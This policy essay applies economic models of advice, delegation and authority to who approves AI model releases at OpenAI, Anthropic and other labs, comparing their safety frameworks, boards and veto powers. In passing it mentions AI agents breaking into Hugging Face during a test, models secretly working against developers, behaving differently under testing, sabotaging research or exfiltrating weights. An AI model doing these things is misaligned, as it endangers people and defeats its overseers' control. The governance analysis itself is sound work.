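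All this evidence comes from settings unlike a company. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 articles, of which 82% used laboratory experiments and only 15% took the adviser's point of view. Participants are typically strangers who never meet, have no past or future together and decide within minutes. Most have no say in whether they receive advice, whereas executives can choose whom to consult. In one experiment described in the review, people said they would choose advisers mainly for competence, but they were more likely to choose those who had expressed positive feelings towards them. This is a reason to be cautious about letting a chief executive appoint the safety advisers, as OpenAI's framework does.

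### Advisers with aims of their own

The advisers in these experiments had nothing to gain from the judge's answer, but real advisers often have a stake in the decision and may slant their advice to suit it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a case in which the adviser knows more than the decision-maker and wants a somewhat different outcome. The adviser's statements are what economists call cheap talk, meaning that they carry no direct penalty and cannot be checked.

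Suppose a new model needs between 0 and 100 days of extra testing, with every length equally likely. Only the safety adviser knows the right number. The chief executive wants exactly that number, but the adviser, who worries more about accidents, always wants 10 days more. On a scale where 100 days is 1, the adviser's bias is 0.1. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the testing time chosen and the time that person wants.

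The adviser cannot credibly report the exact number of days needed. If the chief executive believed such reports, an adviser who knew that 40 days were needed would say 50. If the chief executive subtracted 10 days from every report, the adviser would say 60. No correction would give the adviser a reason to report the true number, so the chief executive cannot learn it from the report.

Vague statements can still be credible. Suppose the adviser says only "short" or "long", with a dividing line at x. The chief executive responds to each with the middle of the range, x/2 for "short" and (1+x)/2 for "long". For the adviser to use the words honestly, the two responses must be equally attractive when the right number is exactly x. The adviser then wants x + 0.1, which must lie halfway between the responses:

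x + 0.1 = ½ [x/2 + (1+x)/2].

This gives x = 0.3, or a cutoff of 30 days. "Short" means that less than 30 days of testing are needed and leads to 15, while "long" means that more than 30 are needed and leads to 65. An adviser who knows that 30 days are needed wants 40, which is 25 days from either response. "Long" covers a much wider range than "short" because the adviser is tempted to exaggerate how much testing is needed. Warnings from an adviser known to worry are therefore less informative than reassurances from the same adviser.

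With this bias, the adviser can credibly send at most two messages. The same reasoning at each dividing line shows that every range must be 40 days, or four times the bias, longer than the one before. With three messages, even if the first range had no length, the other two would have to cover 40 and 80 days, a total of 120 when only 100 are available. Even two messages will fail if the chief executive expects nothing useful from them.

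The squared error from choosing the middle of a range of length d averages d²/12, and the right number falls in that range with probability d. The expected loss across both ranges is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Without advice, the chief executive would always order 50 days, for an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

### The case for handing over the decision

Letting the adviser decide would be better still. The adviser would always choose 10 days too many, so the chief executive's loss would be 0.1², or 0.010.

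| Arrangement | Expected loss | Typical error (square root of the loss) |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive decides without advice | 0.083 | 29 days |
| The chief executive decides after hearing the adviser | 0.031 | 18 days |
| The adviser decides | 0.010 | 10 days |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this holds more generally. A decision-maker does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Delegating but keeping a veto is usually worse than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. In the testing example, delegation beats advice whenever the bias is small enough for the adviser to say anything credible. Once the bias reaches 25 days, the adviser can convey nothing, but delegation still beats deciding alone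 until the bias is about 29 days.

This is the strongest theoretical argument against separating advice from decision. It favours letting the safety group decide if the chief executive is the one who lacks information. But a board that depends on its chief executive for information is also an uninformed decision-maker with a biased adviser, so the same reasoning would have the board leave release decisions to the chief executive, probably without even keeping a veto.

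The argument is weaker when the decision-maker does not know the adviser's bias. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 10 days or 50. Delegation then has an expected loss of (0.01 + 0.25)/2, or 0.13, compared with 0.083 with no adviser. A decision-maker who keeps the decision can ignore the advice, so the expected loss need never exceed 0.083. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) mentions an earlier result of Ottaviani's that advice beats delegation in Crawford and Sobel's model when the bias is uncertain.

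Unequal stakes matter even more, and their effect depends on whether the adviser wants more or less testing than the board. Suppose too little testing is worse for the board than too much, and the board relies on a chief executive who always wants 10 days less than it does. If each shortfall is more than about 23 times as bad as an excess of the same length, the board does better to ignore the chief executive and order about 83 days of testing for every model. If the board instead delegates to a safety adviser who wants 10 days more than it does, its loss is still only 0.010, because the testing is never too short. Where a shortfall could be catastrophic, Dessein's argument supports handing the decision to someone more cautious than the board, but gives very little support to leaving it with someone less cautious.

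The argument also depends on there being a range of possible actions. Garfagnini and colleagues examined accept-or-reject decisions with an adviser who leans towards acceptance, like a loan officer whose pay depends on completed loans. With only two options, the adviser cannot push for slightly more. If the adviser's bias is small, an uninformed decision-maker does best to follow every recommendation, so advice and delegation lead to the same decisions. If the bias is large and the project looks doubtful to begin with, the decision-maker should reject it whatever the adviser recommends, so keeping the decision is strictly better than delegating it.

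Advice does better still when the decision-maker has some independent evidence. A chief executive can then overrule the adviser when that evidence is very strong and follow the advice when the evidence is inconclusive. The chief executive gains further if the adviser can say how strong the case is as well as "yes" or "no". Garfagnini and colleagues also found that advice works better than a rule requiring both people to vote for acceptance. Under that rule, an adviser can be less careful about voting yes because the other person must also agree, as with the judges in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy. The result does not necessarily apply to a safety group with a veto, because such a group is more likely to lean towards rejection.

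Releasing a model involves a yes-or-no decision and also matters of degree, such as how long to test and how many customers to admit. The case for delegation is therefore stronger for setting the terms of a release than for deciding whether to release.

Two further assumptions favour delegation. The first is that nobody can check what the adviser says. If a safety group hands over test results that other engineers can reproduce, the decision-maker does not have to take the group's word, and its bias matters much less. The second is that the adviser already has the relevant information. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* considers an expert who chooses what to investigate. An expert with the power to decide gathers information that serves the expert's own purposes. An expert who must persuade someone else has a reason to study questions that matter to both of them, because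 information that serves only the expert will carry less weight.

### Who really decides

An adviser may control a decision without any right to make it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the principal succeeds, the principal's preferred project goes ahead. If only the subordinate succeeds, the principal approves the subordinate's proposal, because it is usually better than doing nothing and a blind choice could be much worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the principal could have refused.

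Principals who are overloaded or in a hurry give up more real authority to their advisers. Company directors who first see an annual report when it is finished, for example, usually have little choice but to approve it. A chief executive who gets the safety report the night before a launch is in much the same position. If the safety group recommends against the release, it may have nearly the power of a veto. But if the report is favourable, the people who drafted it may have made the real decision, and they are perhaps a few engineers whom no board member has met.

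The obvious remedy is for the principal to get more involved, but subordinates who expect to be overruled have less reason to investigate. In the model, the subordinate's effort falls as E, the probability that the principal will be informed, rises. The subordinate works until the burden of a little more effort equals (1−E)b, where b is what the subordinate gains from getting their preferred project.

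Suppose, using invented numbers, that the principal's favourite project is worth 100 to the principal and the subordinate's is worth 70. If neither of them learns anything, no project goes ahead. Suppose also that the subordinate's probability of success is 1−E, where E is the probability that the principal is informed. A principal who never investigates relies on the subordinate and gets 70. One who is informed 30% of the time gets only about 64, because the subordinate's chance of success drops to 70%. Investigating raises the total only if it leads to an informed choice more than 57% of the time, even before counting the principal's effort. An executive who looks into safety questions now and then could therefore do worse than one who either stays out or studies them properly.

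Subordinates may also hold information back. Aghion and Tirole show that when a subordinate's interests differ enough from the principal's, the subordinate prefers to keep the principal ignorant, because a better-informed principal will overrule more often. A safety team that expects the chief executive to look for reasons to launch might be slow to share early results that seem reassuring.

Executives still have reason to check the work of safety staff. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct and closer checking improves behaviour. Auditing whether a team ran all the tests it reported is monitoring in this sense. A chief executive discourages effort by replacing the team's conclusion with their own. The model also assumes that subordinates work to get their preferred project, whereas many safety researchers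 would investigate a dangerous AI system even without that incentive, at least for a while. Principals can limit the damage by building a reputation for intervening only on matters that are important to them, but major releases matter most to a chief executive, so staff would still expect intervention there.

### People deciding with AI advice

The adviser may also be a machine. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, which Yaniv describes, people combined their own forecasts with a statistical one and gave their own about twice the weight. In later studies, people sometimes preferred human advisers and sometimes algorithms. Trusting AI in the right cases matters more than trusting it the right amount on average. The same person can over-rely on AI by following wrong advice and under-rely on it by rejecting or failing to use good advice.

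*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. People generally did better with AI help than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 69%. Combinations tended to do better than either people or AI alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when it outperformed people. Those experiments used much weaker systems than today's. If the pattern still holds, adding human judgement will now reduce accuracy in more tasks than it did then, because AI outperforms people in more of them.

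More recent medical studies show both kinds of failure. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnostic advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the others, even though all 44 had been trained to use AI. No group worked without AI, so the study does not show how the doctors who got the faulty advice would have done alone.

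Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found that people can also fail to benefit from good advice. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the language models received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in under 35% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Some left out important details when describing the problem, and others did not take up a correct suggestion. Testing the models alone would have missed this failure. A company that plans to have executives consult a model about release risks should test the executives and the model together, including on cases where the model is wrong.

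## Who advises and who decides in AI companies

At OpenAI, an advisory group makes recommendations and the chief executive decides. Anthropic's written policy does not include a standing advisory group. The company's chief executive and a designated safety officer decide together, and its board and an outside trust usually learn of the decision afterwards. Both companies give someone above the chief executive the power to stop at least some releases, but how far that power extends depends on phrases that neither company has publicly defined.

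### What OpenAI's advisory group settles

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises on releases, but it decides several earlier questions. It approves the threat models, which are accounts of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. It decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It also reads the report on each covered model's capabilities and determines whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold. If the evidence is insufficient, it can recommend a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study.

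These early findings shape what the chief executive has to decide. Suppose a new model helps novices with some of the steps in making a pathogen. If the SAG finds that the model is below the High threshold, it can recommend taking no further action, and the chief executive will probably never see a detailed case about biological risk. If it finds that the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and the SAG assesses those too. The SAG therefore has real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. The chief executive makes "all final decisions" and could presumably reject the SAG's finding, but would need a reason to look into it.

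The SAG judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework sets no threshold for how low the probability of such harm must be. It commits the SAG to making its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. This should reduce false rejections, but it also gives a chief executive who dislikes a recommendation grounds to call it excessive.

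OpenAI's first version left less to judgement. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), staff were to score each model's risk after safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. The board had a veto. Until 2025, OpenAI judged safeguards by re-running capability tests on the protected model. It came to consider this method flawed and began assessing each safeguard directly. The newer method is probably more accurate, but it is harder for outsiders to tell when the company has broken its own rule.

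The framework describes the SAG as a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Its chair makes any final decision the group needs, so if five members want to recommend a release and four want more tests, the chair decides what the SAG recommends. The SAG must give the leadership its reasons and describe the risks, but the framework doesn't explicitly require it to pass on a minority's objections. A chief executive could therefore receive a clear recommendation without learning that the group was closely divided. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information.

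The SAG also reviews changes to the framework itself and makes recommendations, but the leadership decides. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker protections, the framework already allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The framework does not require the board to approve the change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the SAG, which would give the group a veto.

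Who prepares the reports for the SAG is in dispute. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI denies disbanding it.

### A framework waiting to be replaced

OpenAI now has two overlapping frameworks. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) described the older *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer framework covers smaller disasters, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who makes deployment decisions.

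The difference matters because OpenAI faces penalties under California law if it breaks the newer framework, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out. The campaign also notes that the newer framework does not make the SAG responsible for approving threat models, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or judging safeguards. Even the written justification for accepting a model's risks only has to draw on the SAG's recommendations "as available and appropriate". It is unclear whether a court would decide that the reference to the older document makes the SAG's full role binding. If it doesn't, OpenAI could bypass much of that role without breaking the California law.

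OpenAI also divides legal responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes and receive material changes to the framework. The framework does not specify whether these directors could stop a release in Europe that the American company wanted.

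On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI did this because it had found that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capability, and because its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, still under the old framework. It does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

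This left a gap in the rules. In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards. It later described safeguards for Astra, but outside the framework. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised these safeguards when it needed them. Whoever judged them therefore had to decide what was good enough while a finished model was awaiting release. A standard set earlier would have been harder to adjust to fit the launch.

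OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 18, 2026, describes a new process in which a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Since the 2025 framework has the SAG review every covered deployment, "may" could signal a weaker role. It could also reflect the larger number of reviews, some of them too minor for the SAG. The new framework should settle this if it lists which decisions must go to the group.

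### The committee above OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024 to advise the full board, and the committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes. That September it became a board oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board could now delay a release until the company had addressed their safety concerns.

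The SSC's powers grew again in 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before allowing the change. According to Not For Private Gain, the SSC can require the corporation to reduce risks and can halt a release. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation, which appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. When those directors make safety and security decisions, they may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

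This last concession gives the directors a duty besides the one Fama and Jensen wanted boards to have, which was to protect shareholders. A director of OpenAI's corporation who votes to release a risky model because it will raise the share price is now breaking the agreement. This would be hard to enforce, because the director could cite another reason for the vote, such as the model's benefits to medicine.

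The SSC's power to halt releases is a veto. Its power to require safeguards goes further, because it lets the committee set conditions for a release. Neither power lets the committee force the company to release a model that the chief executive wants to hold back. The *Preparedness Framework* predates the agreements and gives the board as a whole the power to reverse decisions. Since the concessions were conditions of the restructuring, they would presumably prevail over the framework if the two conflicted.

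It is less clear whether OpenAI needs the SSC's approval before each release or can go ahead unless the committee stops it. Not For Private Gain describes both an approval right and the ability to halt releases. A release that the committee never examines would go ahead only if approval is not required. Kolter has testified to a "final review" of models, which suggests that the committee looks at major releases in advance, but OpenAI has not published the document that defines the committee's authority.

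The difference could be large. In the running example, requiring an independent committee's approval gives 4% false approvals and 19% false rejections. If the committee instead examines one release in four, chosen at random, and halts those it disapproves of, false approvals are 16% and false rejections about 12%. It would do better if it examined 80% of the unsafe releases that the chief executive approved and only 10% of the safe ones. False approvals would then be about 7% and false rejections about 11%. To do this, the committee would need good information about which releases were dangerous before it reviewed them.

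OpenAI has also not publicly explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. Refusing to release a model that can help make weapons clearly counts, but signing a contract with the Pentagon or training a model in a way that makes its reasoning harder to monitor might not. Until OpenAI discloses the contractual language, as Not For Private Gain has asked it to, outsiders cannot tell how much of the company's conduct the committee can control.

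### Anthropic's two signatories

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company's internal experts write a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The report covers publicly available models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models did. Other staff look for weaknesses in the report, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments.

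The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the development and deployment plans that depend on it. They then send their decisions, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The board and the trust can therefore see what critics inside the company thought.

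The RSO decides rather than advises. If the policy means that both people must agree, each has a veto, and the arrangement is a two-person version of Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy. The policy does not specify what happens when they disagree, who appoints the RSO, or on what grounds the company may remove the RSO. An RSO whom the chief executive could dismiss at will would have a weaker veto than the text suggests.

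The RSO's other duties include interpreting the policy, proposing changes to it and receiving reports that staff have broken it. Staff can send such reports to someone else, and a complaint about the RSO must go to at least one board member. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the role from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Chief science and technology officers are well placed to understand a model's risks, but they also have a stake in the research that produced it.

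Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a schedule, so it can release a model between them. The RSO still has to approve relevant deployment decisions, and Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed. For a smaller advance, the company can rely on its existing analysis. This saves a lot of repeated work, and a team with several months to write a report can be more thorough than one with a launch next week. But several small advances could add up to a large one before the next full report. OpenAI's framework reduces this risk by requiring a capabilities report for each covered deployment.

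### When Anthropic's board and trust must approve

Normally the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear about a Risk Report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. But both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report if a major role in the decision is played by "marginal risk", the argument that a company's own models add relatively little danger because other developers' models are dangerous anyway.

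Anthropic allowed for such arguments in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now thinks this could backfire, because if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still commits Anthropic to delay if it has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

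The argument that a release adds little risk when a competitor is worse has some force, but a company with a worse competitor can use it to justify almost any release. Each company in a race could reason the same way, and the total risk would keep rising even though none of them thought it had added much. A decision-maker under commercial pressure is likely to find the argument attractive, so it makes sense to require more approvals when a release depends on it.

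The chief executive, RSO, board and trust all base their approvals on the same Risk Report, so they will share many errors. The extra approvals will therefore change less than they would if the errors were unrelated. With unrelated errors, four approvers who each judged as well as the judges in the running example would together let through only 0.16% of unsafe releases and wrongly block 34% of safe ones.

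The check also depends on someone recognising that it applies. Anthropic must include extra analysis, such as a comparison with competitors, if it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. The board and trust have to approve the decision only if marginal risk plays a "major role". The policy does not assign anyone to decide how large the role is. The chief executive and RSO will probably judge that, and they could keep the decision to themselves by presenting the comparison with competitors as a supporting point. The board and trust would still receive the report afterwards and could object.

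The LTBT gained further powers in April 2026. It can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing the reviewers. The company must also brief it regularly. But the chief executive and RSO propose changes to the policy and the board approves them, while the trust is only consulted. The board could therefore remove the trust's power to approve reviewers even if the trustees objected.

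The trust's main protection against this is its role in choosing the board. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes Anthropic's original plan from 2023, under which five trustees would elect a majority of the directors within four years. Directors elected by the trust might be reluctant to weaken it. But electing directors is a slow way to influence a release, because a new director arrives long after most of the decisions the trustees might have wanted to change.

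### Outside reviewers

Neither company gives outside reviewers a vote on releases. Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need to assess the risk. The chief executive, RSO, board and LTBT can each determine that such information is missing. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross that threshold is for AI to contribute to doubling the pace of AI progress.

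The first condition has recently become hard to apply. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. But the duty to obtain a review depends on whether a model has crossed the threshold. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold as a company without having any model that triggers the duty.

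Anthropic has sought outside review. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wrote *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) after seeing a private version of the report and other unpublished data. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material affected the review's conclusions.

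Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive and RSO have already approved the report, so the review comes too late to advise on that approval, though it may change their next decision or lead them to withdraw a model. Anthropic hopes to move towards having the full review finished before the board and trust consider the report. That would help most in marginal-risk cases, where those two bodies still have a decision to make.

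OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November 2026, with "embedded assessors" from four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers debug them, so its role is closer to a developer's than to an independent release reviewer's.

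Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors have narrower access than employees. Their findings could still influence a release if the SAG or SSC reads them in time. The *Preparedness Framework* already allows the SAG to seek independent expert opinions as part of the evidence for its recommendation, but leaves the choice to the group.

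### Google DeepMind and other companies

Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a forum called Launch Review approves releases, while the company's safety councils advise. Google's February 2025 version named three councils that might review and approve the company's plans when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A forum can bring more kinds of expertise to a decision than one executive can. But it is harder to know whom to hold responsible for a forum's mistake than for a mistake at a company where one or two named officers must give approval.

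Many AI companies have published safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability as a common feature, but the details vary. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, staff recommend a deployment, and the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Under Amazon's 2025 framework, senior leaders approve the safeguards for any model that crosses a dangerous threshold. Under Meta's 2025 framework, reviewers assess the remaining risk, and a leadership team approves the release or requests more tests or safeguards. In its August 2025 framework, xAI planned to make a named person responsible for each major risk but did not specify who approves a release. None of these four documents gave an advisory body a veto or set out how a board could reverse a particular release. A board can usually overrule executives anyway,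 but without a written procedure it may not learn of a disputed release in time to act.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules compared

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most in the stage at which someone can object to a decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can object before the chief executive decides, but the chief executive can go ahead anyway. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer helps make the decision, and most formal scrutiny from outside management comes afterward.

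| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | Staff, in reports on each covered model | Internal experts, in a Risk Report every three to six months and in extra analyses of much more capable models |
| Who recommends? | The SAG | No standing body; staff and some outsiders comment on the Risk Report |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the RSO |
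| Who appoints the main safety reviewers? | The leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair | The policy does not specify who appoints the RSO |
| Who else must approve? | Possibly the SSC, on safety and security matters; the exact terms are unpublished | The board and LTBT, if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Who can stop or reverse a decision? | The SSC can halt a release, and the board can reverse a decision | The board and LTBT can refuse approval in marginal-risk cases; the policy sets out no other procedure for reversal |
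| Who chooses outside reviewers? | OpenAI | Anthropic, with the LTBT's approval |
| Who can change the rules? | The leadership, after a recommendation from the SAG | The board, after a proposal from the chief executive and RSO and consultation with the LTBT |

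## When an adviser should have the power to stop a decision

The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to have a veto. Whether that would improve decisions depends mainly on how the chief executive weighs the harm from an unsafe release against the harm from a needless delay.

Suppose a company proposes 1,000 releases over the years, of which 50 are unsafe. Its adviser flags 40 of the unsafe ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. A chief executive who obeys every flag avoids 40 unsafe releases at the price of 95 needless delays. If an unsafe release costs A and a needless delay costs R, obeying pays when

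40A > 95R, or A/R > 2.4 (roughly).

Fewer than a third of the 135 releases the adviser flags are unsafe, but anyone who thinks an unsafe release is at least two and a half times as bad as a delay should hold back all of them. The adviser also misses 10 unsafe releases among the 865 it doesn't flag. Someone who thinks an unsafe release is more than about 86 times as bad as a delay should hold back all 865 too.

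### When advice is enough

A veto helps when the chief executive's ratio of A to R is below 2.4 and the public's is above it. A chief executive whose ratio is above 2.4 will obey the flags voluntarily. A veto then adds nothing, even if the public's ratio is ten times higher, because both ratios lead to the same decisions.

| Company's ratio | Public's ratio | What the company does with flags | What a veto adds |
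|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | Obeys them | Nothing |
| 1.25 | 50 | Ignores them | Stops 40 unsafe releases and delays 95 safe ones, and the public gains |
| 0.5 | 1 | Ignores them | Stops and delays the same releases, but the public loses |
| 5 | 1 | Obeys them, although the public would rather it did not | Nothing, because a veto cannot force a release |

Gaps like the one in the second row could easily arise. Suppose an unsafe release does $500 million of damage, of which the company pays $50 million. A needless delay costs the company $40 million in sales but the public only $10 million, because most customers use a rival's model in the meantime. The ratio is then 1.25 for the company and 50 for the public. Over the 1,000 releases, a veto costs the company $1.8 billion and saves the public about $19 billion. Senator Adam Schiff made a similar argument in October 2026, according to MeriTalk's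 *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. He cited the profit motive and competition, which puts companies that prioritize safety at a disadvantage.

Making the company pay for more of the damage is an alternative to a veto. If courts charged it a little over $95 million of the $500 million, its ratio would pass 2.4 and advice would be enough again. But liability works poorly when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, or when nobody can trace the harm to a particular model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants regulation in addition to liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi, doubts much of Amodei's plan but agrees on this point.

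A veto can also do harm when the company and the public agree on how bad each kind of mistake is, because it may prevent the chief executive from using what they know. Suppose both consider an unsafe release 10 times as bad as a needless delay, and the chief executive has evidence that would correctly clear 60 of the 95 flagged safe releases but wrongly clear 4 of the 40 flagged unsafe ones. Acting on that evidence would avoid 60 needless delays and do as much harm as 40. A rule that made every flag final would lose this net benefit, which is equivalent to avoiding 20 needless delays.

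### What the veto covers

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, shows how a power to stop AI systems can fail to cover the incident that inspired it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would apparently not have applied.

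Either a test result or someone's judgement can trigger a stop. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed an automatic trigger, under which a developer whose model failed a set of evaluations would pause certain research and development, other developers would pause related work, and all of them would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei has suggested a similar checkpoint, where a model that reached a set capability level could advance only with evidence of specific safety properties. With an automatic trigger, nobody has to find the courage to object. But it catches only the dangers that the tests measure, and a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

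A trigger based on judgement can catch unexpected dangers, but people will argue about its wording. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). A company could accept that the risk was catastrophic but spend months disputing that it was imminent. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) cites the precedent of a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after Congress passed it.

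A veto over public release also does not cover dangers that arise before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists several. Thieves could steal the model, employees could secretly misuse it, or the model could sabotage research or copy its weights out of the company, perhaps during training. A veto over release alone might make some of these risks worse, because a company that cannot sell its best model has more reason to use it internally, including to build the next one.

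If the veto extends to training and internal use, the veto-holder needs fixed points at which to intervene, such as the start of a large training run, the first use by employees outside the team, and the first use of the model to improve its successor. A public release has a date, but training can last for months and staff may try many unfinished versions.

### Silence and deadlines

If a reviewer neither approves nor objects, the company can either release the model or hold it. The Institute for Security and Technology found a proposal for mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, weak because CAISI could not block a release and developers could release their models if it missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing.

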